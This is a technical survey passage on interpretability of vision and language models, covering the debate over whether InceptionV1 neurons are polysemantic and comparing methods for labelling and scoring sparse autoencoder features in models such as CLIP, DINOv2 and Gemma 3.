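In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people behind the original reading, withdrew it. His essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, he describes returning to the grid of cats and cars, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spending a few seconds asking what single thing it might show. His answer was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and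 the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

If the neuron detects V shapes rather than cats and cars, it should also respond to other pointed things. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron is also active for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are much stronger evidence than the original grid, which fits both readings.

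HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The V interpretation also has to account for the cat legs in the original description. Splayed legs do make a V, but fewer people would have predicted them from the label.

Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "pose neurons", each detecting one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. If so, the people who studied the network grouped images by the objects in them and missed the shapes the images shared. Cammarata proposes describing neurons without using groups of nouns.

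Cammarata argues more broadly in the essay that networks learn in one way, by grouping similar things. On this view, apparently arbitrary mixtures often result from "recursive generalisation", where a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, because no later part of the network reads out the combination.

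Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to the architecture and weak tools. When researchers first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After retraining the network with architectural improvements but the same size and data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds of car.

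This seems to conflict with the 2023 human experiments, in which newer vision models were no easier to interpret than the original InceptionV1, but the two studies measured different things. Zimmermann and colleagues compared existing models by asking participants to predict activations, while Cammarata changed one network and judged its neurons by inspection. Running the same prediction task on the retrained network would show how much of the improvement other people can see.

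Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata notes in a footnote that including weaker activations changes these figures. One neuron's strong activations are about the Titanic, for example, but its weak ones also include other voyages and steam engines.

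An earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The blog thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Even in this comparison, both the tools and the way the neurons are read have changed, and the standard for "one meaning" may have changed too.

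### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

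The objection has force because an inventive observer who can choose any level of abstraction can nearly always find a description that covers any nine pictures, and "pointed things" is broad enough to be suspect. The V reading is easier to defend than most because it also implies which images should *not* activate the neuron. It is harder to argue that an offshoot such as "do it yourself" has the same meaning. Its history explains how it came to share a neuron with "iy", but someone who knew only "iy" couldn't have predicted it.

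Nanda also worries about completeness. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects might take part in something quite different when it is active together with another neuron. No set of top images can rule this out, because each set shows only one unit.

Other researchers looked for coherence in what neurons do instead of in what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reports results from Anthropic's work on language models. The researchers interpreted what each neuron adds to the model's output, then tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

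One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the name "John" to the output, but an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

The result partly supports Cammarata. It means that a neuron rarely pushes the model towards unrelated things at once, but the neuron may still add different concepts on different occasions. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, also conclude that most neurons have only one role or one dominant role, but concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

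The results of all these audits also depend on the texts used. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the important test is whether an explanation still predicts the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for results on nonsense text, newly invented patterns and malicious prompts. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same dependence on the choice of text in BERT. A similar test for vision could include drawings, medical scans and colour-inverted photographs.

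The dispute has limited consequences for vision autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream has no ready-made neurons to compare its features with, and the V reading doesn't show that every autoencoder feature is clean. It does mean that a grid of apparently unrelated top images is weak evidence of polysemanticity, since the viewer may have missed what the images share.

### Features that avoid the object

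DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, which are active around an object but not on it, are a harder case, because their top images do share an obvious subject and the obvious label is still misleading. Fel and colleagues found them by asking which features a linear ImageNet classifier relies on. For a class with weight vector $w$, the importance of feature $i$ is

$$\bar{z}_i\,(D_i \cdot w)$$

which is the feature's average strength times the overlap between its direction and the class. For rabbits, foxes and cats, an "Elsewhere" feature was among the three most important.

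Different ways of showing the rabbit feature's top images lead to different labels.

| What the labeller sees | Likely label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | "Rabbit" | The feature is inactive on the rabbit |
| Heatmaps, or crops around the strongest patch | "Grass" | The same grass without a rabbit doesn't activate it |
| Heatmaps, plus copies with the rabbit removed | "Surroundings of a rabbit" | None of the above |

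Without heatmaps, this feature would look the same as an ordinary rabbit detector. The label "rabbit" would work well for some uses, since the feature indicates that a rabbit is in the picture, but it would fail for locating the rabbit.

Ranking images by mean strength can make the mistake in the second row more likely. Suppose the feature is active only outside the rabbit, and equally strong on every patch there. An image with a distant rabbit covering 20 of 256 patches then has 236 active patches, while a close-up with the rabbit covering 150 has 106. The distant view would score more than twice as high as the close-up, so the top images would be mostly meadow.

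Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a kind of conditional negation, meaning that the object exists but this token isn't part of it. They suggest that such features could help classification by outlining the object or spreading the evidence over many tokens. Absorption could produce a similar pattern without any negation in the model. A general feature for "rabbit in the image" might be off on the rabbit itself because features for ears and fur already supply its direction there. To tell the two explanations apart, one could measure how far DINOv2's raw activations extend along the feature's direction on the rabbit and around it. If they extend equally far, the feature is off on the rabbit because of the autoencoder.

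Heatmaps are more helpful for other features in the same dictionary. The 50 most important features for segmentation, the task of dividing an image into labelled regions, all follow the outlines of things such as animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. Whole images would suggest labels like "tower" for some of these features, but a heatmap shows the narrow line of active patches along the edge.

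For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues had to alter the images as well. They blurred away shadows, smoothed textures while keeping outlines, or kept only fine detail, and recorded how each important feature's activation changed. The features fell into three main groups, which depended on perspective lines, shadows and soft lighting, or changes between sharp and smooth texture. Some features responded to a mixture. A photograph of a railway line contains all these cues, so seeing it among a feature's top images would not reveal which one the feature uses.

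## Turning images into written labels

The most direct way to label a feature is to look at its top-activating images and write down what they have in common. Labelling 32,000 features at one minute each would take one person about 530 hours, or more than 13 weeks of full-time work. Having a second person label them too doubles the total time, and if the dictionary is retrained, all the features may need to be labelled again.

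Wittenmayer and colleagues hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk to name features from their CLIP dictionary. For each feature, annotators saw its five top images with the active regions marked, and gave a name of one or two words, or "NA" if no name fitted. The team paid $0.10 per answer, estimated that each would take 15 seconds, and aimed for five answers per feature. At those rates, naming 32,000 features would cost $16,000 and take about 670 hours of work. The team threw out the answers of anyone who chose "NA" almost every time.

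Even careful people may label the same images differently. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that a "dog" feature may stand for dogs in general, for one breed or for an action. Adding annotators doesn't settle which meaning is right if the images fit all three.

### Matching features to a word list

CLIP makes a much cheaper method possible, because its text encoder gives words vectors in the same space as images. The simplest version uses no images at all. It takes a feature's direction $D_i$ and a list of words $V$, computes the text vector $t_v$ of every word, and picks the word with the highest cosine similarity:

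$$\text{label}_i = \arg\max_{v \in V} \frac{D_i \cdot t_v}{\|D_i\|\,\|t_v\|}$$

Comparing 32,000 features with 20,000 words, each represented by a vector of 512 numbers, takes about 650 billion operations, or well under a second on a graphics card. Rao and colleagues used this method for their CLIP dictionary in *Discover-then-Name*.

Wittenmayer and colleagues found that labelling a feature with the text whose vector is most similar to its direction works well for the general features in the first group of their Matryoshka dictionary but fails for the more specific features in later groups. The directions of these later features may leave out what earlier features already cover. Suppose the direction for "turtle" is $(1, 0)$ and a later feature with direction $(0, 1)$ adds what distinguishes a leatherback turtle. If the text vector for "leatherback turtle" is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the one for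 "leather" is $(0, 1)$, the later feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "leatherback turtle" and 1 with "leather", so it gets the wrong label.

Their solution is to add the directions of the feature's parents before comparing it with the words. In the example, the sum is $(1, 1)$, which has a similarity of 0.99 with "leatherback turtle" and 0.71 with "leather". To find the parents, they measure how often feature $i$ is active on the patches where feature $j$ is active, weighting each patch by the strength of $j$:

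$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\, i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} z_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\, j \text{ active}} z_{jp}}$$

Here $z_{jp}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on patch $p$. If $C_{ij}$ reaches a set threshold, $i$ counts as a parent of $j$, and the label becomes

$$\text{label}_j = \arg\max_{v \in V}\ \cos\Big(D_j + \sum_{i \in \text{parents}(j)} D_i + b,\ t_v\Big)$$

where $b$ is the typical activation from the decoder. Counting by patch is important. Cows and fields often appear in the same photograph, so counting by image could make "field" a parent of "cow", but the two features are rarely active on the same patch.

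The formula gives each parent as much weight as the feature, so a feature with several parents could end up with a name that describes the parents instead. In the naming study, the automatic names were closer in meaning to the annotators' names than randomly drawn names were. The difference was highly significant, but random names are a weak baseline, and Wittenmayer and colleagues say there is room for improvement.

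A fixed word list also causes errors because the method returns the nearest word even when none fits, as with features for the left side of an image or the area around a rabbit. Requiring a minimum similarity removes the worst matches but leaves many features unnamed, as it did in Zaigrajew and colleagues' dictionaries.

The cosine calculation also requires the feature's direction to lie in the space that CLIP's text encoder uses. CLIP's training compares text only with the final image vector, so directions from an earlier layer aren't in that space. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its features can't be compared with words in this way at any layer.

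*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the mismatch by making CLIP's own representation sparse during training, so that the same features respond to both images and text. A feature can then be named by finding which of 98,619 words activate it most, just as its top images are found. For most features, the top words matched the top images. The top images for "dog", for example, included photographs, abstract logos and printed text. The method requires training a new CLIP model, so it can't label the features of an existing one.

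### Using CLIP to label other models

A model without a text side can still be labelled if a separate CLIP model looks at the same images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced this approach for neurons, before researchers trained autoencoders on vision transformers. It has three steps:

1. Run a set of images and a list of words through CLIP, and compute the overlap between every image and every word.
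2. Run the same images through the model under study, and record the neuron's average activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose overlaps with the images best match the neuron's activations.

Feature strengths can take the place of neuron activations in step 2. For step 3, plain cosine similarity performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. A better score for word $v$ uses the set $B$ of the neuron's top images:

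$$\sum_{x \in B} \log p(v \mid x) - \lambda \log p(v)$$

The probabilities come from CLIP. The first term favours words that fit all the top images, and the second penalises words that fit almost any image, such as "photograph". Oikarinen and Weng got their best results with a softer version, in which each image belongs to $B$ with some probability. Their software labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

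One test of the word list used the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. The average similarity in meaning between the assigned and correct labels was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. It rose to 0.97 when the list consisted of the ImageNet class names. This suggests that most of the error came from missing words rather than from matching words to neurons, though a researcher labelling hidden features has no such list of correct names. With the 20,000-word list, replacing ImageNet's images with the small photographs of CIFAR-100 lowered the similarity from 0.53 to 0.37.

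Hidden neurons have no known correct labels. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% on average. Autoencoder features may be harder to label because many are active on only a few patches. CLIP compares words with the whole image, so for a feature that responds to a small bee on a flower, "flower" may score higher than "bee".

Kravets and colleagues use a different method that also works with DINOv2. They connect a vision model to a language model that already has text autoencoders with labelled features. The connection is a projector, a single matrix that turns patch tokens into vectors the language model can process. Both models stay fixed while the projector learns to minimise

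$$L = L_{text} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} \|\text{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell) - e_\ell\|^2$$

where $L_{text}$ measures how well the language model answers questions about the image, $e_\ell$ is an image patch's vector at layer $\ell$ of the language model, and $M$ is a chosen set of layers. The second term rewards patch vectors that the text autoencoders can reconstruct. Each patch then activates text features, whose labels are available in Neuronpedia, a public database.

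With this term, the strongest labels matched something in the image about three times as often as without it. The vision model strongly affected where the labels appeared. When a label named an object in the image, the patch that most activated the text feature was inside that object's bounding box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, but only 20.1% of the time for CLIP. These figures are for the smallest language model tested, and CLIP did somewhat better with larger ones.

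The method labels image patches rather than the features of a vision autoencoder, and it can return only concepts in the text dictionary. Training pushes the patches to fit that dictionary, so a visual distinction with no counterpart in the text features may disappear.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can describe a feature in a phrase or sentence instead of choosing from a list. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) built an early pipeline that does this in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 131,072 features on layer 25 of the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT-8B, so the features came from image patches that the language model had already processed, not from a vision encoder. For each feature, they found the five images with the highest mean activation in a set of 46,684 and blacked out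 the inactive patches. They then used a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, to look for a common pattern, and allowed it to answer that it had found none.

GPT-4o judged the explanations to be consistent with the active regions in 89% of 600 cases. Human experts agreed in only 75% of 120 judgements on a smaller sample, with rates ranging from 60% to 95% depending on the type of concept. A pipeline that uses one model to write labels and another to check them may therefore overstate how good the labels are.

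The wording of the prompt also affects the labels. Ferrando and colleagues ask the model for a single sentence, tell it to ignore the mask or heatmap, and add, "Favor a more general interpretation." The last instruction discourages labels that fit only the five images shown, but it could also lead the model to label a dalmatian feature "dog".

The most systematic error they describe is naming the wrong part of the picture. The model labelled one feature's top images "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", although the feature appears to respond to the branches. Ferrando and colleagues' comparison showed that masks make this mistake much less common than heatmaps do. However, masks also hide the surroundings that the model might need to recognise an object.

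Models can also describe things that aren't there. In one example from *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, the marked regions of three insect photographs showed no body part in common. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL described a transparent, slightly curved wing, and GPT-5 mini listed wings, legs and a glossy body. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered that the regions shared no visible trait.

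With only one image, the model cannot separate the feature from everything else in the picture. In the insect project, descriptions from a single image often covered several body parts, while those from three images focused on the part the images shared.

Showing the model contrasting images could reduce some of these errors, just as copies with the rabbit removed help to identify DINOv2's "Elsewhere" feature. Both Zhang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues show the model only images that activate the feature. Good contrasting images are harder to find than top images because they must resemble the top images in everything except what activates the feature.

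Labels from models are much cheaper than labels from people. For a prompt with three insect images and a short answer, the insect project paid about $0.004 per description for the large Qwen model through a public service and $0.0008 for GPT-5 mini. At those prices, 32,000 labels would cost about $130 with Qwen or $26 with GPT-5 mini, compared with $16,000 for five human answers per feature. At the project's reported speed, running Qwen on two H100 cards would take about 77 hours. Using more or larger images would raise these costs.

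### Labels from a blank image

All the errors in the last few paragraphs start with photographs that contain more than the feature responds to. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this by using no photographs. Their method works on vision encoders that are part of a vision-language model:

1. Give the model an image in which every pixel is white.
2. At the layer where the autoencoder was trained, add the feature's direction to the activation of every patch: $a_j \leftarrow a_j + \alpha D_i$.
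3. Let the rest of the vision encoder and the language model run as usual.
4. Ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image.

The strength $\alpha$ must be large enough to affect the description, and the team chose it using 500 features. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

For the feature with the bird on the branch, this method produced the label "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". The label leaves out the bird because the model's input didn't include one. The method was also good at finding low-level features such as textures and repeating patterns.

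Zhang and colleagues tried something similar in 2024. They set each of 100 object features, one at a time, to a fixed value and asked LLaVA what it saw in a white image. Only 11 of the features changed the answer. But they altered features inside the language model, while Ferrando and colleagues alter the vision encoder, so the low figure is only weak evidence against the newer method.

Ferrando and colleagues compared the labels using autoencoders with 8,192 features, trained on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They also tested a combination, in which the language model is given the five top images and the feature's direction is added to their activations. The table gives the probability that an image generated from the label activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does, which would be about 50% for a useless label.

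| Source of the label | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered blank image | 67.5% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Top images with masks | 72.3% | 78.2% | 76.8% |
| Top images with heatmaps | 79.1% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Steered top images with masks | 78.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Steered top images with heatmaps | 83.8% | 90.8% | 83.3% |

Steering a blank image gives worse labels than top images do, but adding steering to the top images improves their labels on every measure. In the later layer of Gemma 3, however, the steered blank image did best at identifying the active region (an overlap of 0.204, compared with 0.196 for the combination with masks), although Ferrando and colleagues write that the combination is best on all their measures. Adding steering also leaves most of the confusion between foreground and background. In the comparison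 of heatmaps and masks for Gemma 3, it only reduced the number of such mistakes with heatmaps from 125 to 116.

The labels depend on the feature and not only on the prompt. When the team added random directions of the same length, the score for the middle layer of Gemma 3 fell to 43.9%. However, a language model may describe something that isn't there. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a white surface when shown the blank image without steering, but the largest described a bird in flight, even though it wrote the best labels overall. Labels that resemble the unsteered answer are therefore suspect, so it helps to check that answer first.

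Agreement between the two basic methods is a useful sign of quality, because top-image labels that were more similar to the blank-image label for the same feature did better when tested on generated images. Using a blank-image label as a check takes little computation, since it needs no search through a dataset and the prompt contains one image instead of five. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that generating a blank-image label takes just over a fifth of the computation needed for a top-image label.

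A label from steering describes the feature's effect on the model's output, while top images show what activates the feature. These can differ, as they did for the Llama neuron that adds the name "John". If a feature normally covers a small area, steering every patch at once may also produce a result that doesn't match its normal role. The method also needs a language model that can process the vision encoder's output. DINOv2 doesn't come with one, so a researcher would first have to train a projector like the one Kravets and colleagues used.

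### From a concept to its features

If a dictionary has labels, the simplest way to find the features that represent a given concept is to search the labels by meaning. Ferrando and colleagues did this for depth and perspective, which earlier work had reported as unique to DINOv2, and found features for both in Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder. This search only finds features with good labels and misses concepts spread over several features.

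Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, searches the feature strengths directly. The input is the name of a concept, and the output is a small set of features with suggested strengths for removing the concept from an image or adding it. The selection works as follows:

1. Generate images of the concept and of other concepts, and record the feature strengths on every patch.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the patches that show the named object.
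3. Rank the features by how much more they contribute to the total activation on this object than on other objects.
4. Train a simple classifier to separate the object's patches from the background, using only the top $k$ features.
5. Find the smallest $k$, up to 64, for which the classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with all the features.

If $\mu_i(c)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on regions that show concept $c$, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ is its average on the other concepts' regions, the score in step 3 is

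$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

A feature that makes up 6% of the activation on horses and 1% on other objects has a score of 0.05. Step 5 uses binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time, so it trains about six classifiers instead of 64.

Selecting features with ESSI takes about 28 trillion operations per concept, or less than a second at the peak speed of an RTX 3090. SAeUron, an earlier method that generates many images to test its choices, takes about 250 quadrillion, or two hours. Much of the reduction comes from using simple classifiers, since two other classifier-based methods in Baker's comparison needed just as little computation and gave similar results. SAeUron is still better at removing concepts. It scored 0.96 on a measure that combines removing the target object with keeping the others,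 compared with 0.83 for ESSI with its automatic setting, which takes little computation. ESSI reached 0.91 with a search for the best strength, but that search takes about 1,000 times as much computation as selecting the features.

Baker tested ESSI on 20 kinds of objects in the image generator SDXL-Turbo, not on a vision encoder. The selection steps should carry over to DINOv2 because they need only images and masks, not a text encoder in the model under study. But the classifier only has to separate the object from its background. A feature for four-legged animals could pass that test for "horse" if it was more active, on average, on horses than on the other objects. The method also returns a set of features even if the dictionary has none for the concept, so the classifier's accuracy should be reported with the set.

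### Labelling body traits in insect photographs

*Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* combines several of these steps to describe insect bodies. Biologists use traits such as wing shape or leg colour to study how species interact with their environment, but recording them by hand is slow. The team trained a ReLU autoencoder with 24,576 features on DINOv2-B activations from BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insect photographs. Only the roughly 9% of photographs with species labels go through the rest of the pipeline.

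For each species $s$, the software counts the images $n_s(i)$ on which feature $i$ is strongly active and converts the counts to shares:

$$f_s(i) = \frac{n_s(i)}{\sum_j n_s(j)}$$

The software does the same for the genus, the group of closely related species to which $s$ belongs. It selects a feature if both shares exceed a threshold and the species share is higher than the genus share. This favours traits that set a species apart from its relatives. If a genus has only one species in the data, the two shares are equal, so the software selects no features.

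The software then draws boxes around the patches where a selected feature is active, and gives Qwen2.5-VL three marked photographs of the species. The model must first classify each box as a body part or background, then describe each part, and finally list the traits that all three photographs share. A typical result is "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented". Each description applies to a feature in a particular species, so the same feature can get different descriptions in different insects.

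The finished dataset has 80,800 descriptions of 19,100 images, covering 736 species. Generating it took 193 hours on two H100 cards. The language model took up nearly all of that time, since DINOv2 and the autoencoder together take only about 7 milliseconds per image.

The number of descriptions depends heavily on the threshold. From 1,000 images, a threshold of 0.003 gave 7,897 descriptions, 0.006 gave 785, and 0.01 gave 20. The shares for a species add up to one, so at most 100 features can exceed 0.01, and if an insect has hundreds of active features, few of them will exceed it. The average rating was lower at 0.01 (3.58 out of 5) than at 0.003 (3.91), although the team describes a higher threshold as more precise.

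A rating of 4 means the body part is correct and the description has one minor error. The same language model scored 3.15 when given three photographs without the autoencoder's boxes, so the boxes made a clear difference. The smaller Qwen model hardly benefited, scoring 2.90 with boxes and 2.85 without. GPT-5 mini had the highest rating with boxes, 4.04, although it invented body parts in the example above. Each rating is based on only 30 descriptions, and all the raters were among the paper's authors.

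The team also used the descriptions to fine-tune BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, and tested it on photographs of insects in the wild. Its accuracy at naming species without further training rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Fine-tuning on the same images with only the species names gave 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added only 0.3 percentage points.

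## Scoring features and labels

People can rate only a small sample of the labels in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, so scoring the whole dictionary has to be automated. Some scores measure how similar a feature's images are, some measure how well a label predicts where the feature is active, and others measure how closely features match human-annotated concepts. A feature can score well on one measure and badly on another, and some popular scores barely differ between trained and untrained autoencoders.

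### How alike a feature's images are

The Monosemanticity Score needs no label. Pach and colleagues, who propose it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Run a large set of images through a separate vision model, the reference encoder, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between the vectors of every two images.
2. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result $\tilde{a}_n$ for image $n$.
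3. Average the similarities, weighting each pair of images by the product of its two activations:

$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots and 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler photograph. The score is then $0.738 / 0.98 \approx 0.75$. If the ruler activated the feature as strongly as the first parrot, the score would fall to 0.35.

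ImageNet's 50,000 validation images form 1.25 billion pairs, but nobody has to go through them one by one. If $e_n$ is the reference vector of image $n$, scaled to length 1, the formula becomes

$$MS = \frac{\left\|\sum_n \tilde{a}_n e_n\right\|^2 - \sum_n \tilde{a}_n^2}{\left(\sum_n \tilde{a}_n\right)^2 - \sum_n \tilde{a}_n^2}$$

With vectors of 768 numbers, scoring 32,000 features this way takes about 2.5 trillion operations, a fraction of a second at the peak speed of an RTX 3090.

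To test whether people's judgments match the score, Pach and colleagues gave 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a total of 1,000 questions. For each question, three workers saw the top 16 images for each of two units, which were either autoencoder features or raw coordinates of CLIP's activations, and chose the set whose images looked more similar and focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time.

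People agreed with the score more often when the two features' scores were further apart. Agreement was 56.6% for gaps below 0.1, little better than guessing, and 100% for gaps between 0.8 and 0.9. The study covered small and large gaps about equally, but large gaps are uncommon in a real dictionary. The preprint's appendix reports a mean score of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19 for one Matryoshka dictionary with 3,072 features. Two random features from such a dictionary would typically differ by about 0.2, a gap at which people agreed with the score roughly two-thirds of the time. The score can separate clear features from messy ones, but it can't reliably rank features of similar quality.

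In dictionaries no wider than CLIP's activations, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. In dictionaries 64 times as wide, the best feature always scored 1.00. A perfect score can mean little, because a feature active on only two images is scored by the similarity of that one pair, and the two could be copies of the same photograph. Averages are more informative. For Matryoshka dictionaries on CLIP's final image vectors, the average rose from 0.16 at a width of 768 to 0.23 at 3,072, then fell to 0.13 at 49,152. Sparser codes had higher averages, with 0.37 for $k = 1$ and 0.07 for $k = 50$.

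Raw coordinates of CLIP's activations scored only 0.01, but they are a weak baseline. A coordinate is nonzero on every image, so after rescaling, almost every image gets a middling weight. The score is then close to the average similarity between two ImageNet photographs, which would explain why all the coordinates score almost exactly the same. Part of the features' advantage therefore comes from being zero on most images. Setting all but a coordinate's highest values to zero would make the comparison fairer.

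The reference encoder also affects the scale, so scores from different reference encoders are not comparable. Raw coordinates scored 0.01 with DINOv2-B and 0.48 with a base-sized CLIP model.

A more basic limitation is that the score compares whole images. A feature for stripes might be active on zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings, which have little else in common, so it would score low however consistently it detected stripes. CLIP's "Brazil" feature would have the same problem. General features also score lower than specific ones, so a low score may only mean that a concept is broad. When Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, the average score was 0.06 in the smallest group, which has three features, and 0.24 in the last and largest group.

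### Predicting activations from a label

A label should allow someone who has never seen a feature to predict where it will be active. Researchers had already turned this idea into an automatic score for language models. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted it to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, with captions in place of text:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describe the textures, shapes and colours in every cell.
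2. Average the feature's activation over the patches in each cell, and convert it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. Find the feature's ten top images. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask for the concept they share.
4. Give a language model this concept and the captions from ten other images, of which five are the remaining top images and five are random. Ask it to predict the activation in all 160 cells.
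5. Compute the correlation between the predictions $\hat{y}$ and the true activations $y$:

$$AIS = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

The autointerpretability score is the correlation between a feature's true and predicted activations. If the true activations in four cells are 8, 6, 1 and 1 and the predictions are 9, 4, 0 and 3, the score is 0.88. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

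A good score doesn't guarantee a complete label. In one example, Gemma 4 labelled a feature as responding to green vegetation, and predictions from this label had a correlation of 0.76 with the held-out activations. But one of the cells used to produce the label showed only a cloudy sky, and the feature was as active there as on a leaf. All the photographs were of birds, so the feature may respond to backgrounds in general.

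Chiaburu and colleagues compared the method with people on two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five top images with the activations written on them, described the concept, and then predicted activations in ten other images. Sixteen participants remained after the team removed those whose descriptions were missing or very vague. Across 14 images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or strong. The model predicted better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

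In a stronger check, shuffling the captions reduced the average score over 100 features from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry relevant information. The score also depends on the language model. For the same features, it was 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter version. A low score can therefore result from a poor caption or a weak model as well as an unclear feature.

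The full study covered three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three image collections. The table shows the results for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The overlap column gives the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary.

| Autoencoder | Vision model | Features active | Variance explained | Overlap | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
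| ReLU | DINOv2 | 50% | 92.5% | 0.31 | 0.0059 | 0.28 |
| ReLU | ViT | 50% | 93.0% | 0.21 | 0.0808 | 0.21 |
| ReLU | SigLIP | 50% | 97.8% | 0.21 | 0.0033 | 0.35 |
| TopK | DINOv2 | 20% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.0026 | 0.08 |
| TopK | ViT | 20% | 91.9% | 0.92 | 0.0489 | 0.05 |
| TopK | SigLIP | 20% | 97.3% | 1.00 | 0.0023 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | DINOv2 | 0.8% | 97.9% | 0.95 | 0.0010 | 0.43 |
| Matching pursuit | ViT | 0.8% | 89.1% | 0.93 | 0.0101 | 0.42 |
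| Matching pursuit | SigLIP | 0.8% | 95.6% | 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.32 |

Only the matching pursuit autoencoders are sparse in the usual sense. Each dictionary has 12,288 features, so the ReLU autoencoders used about 6,100 features on every patch and the TopK ones about 2,450, although the patch vectors have only 384 or 768 dimensions. The study therefore shows little about how ordinary sparse ReLU or TopK autoencoders would score.

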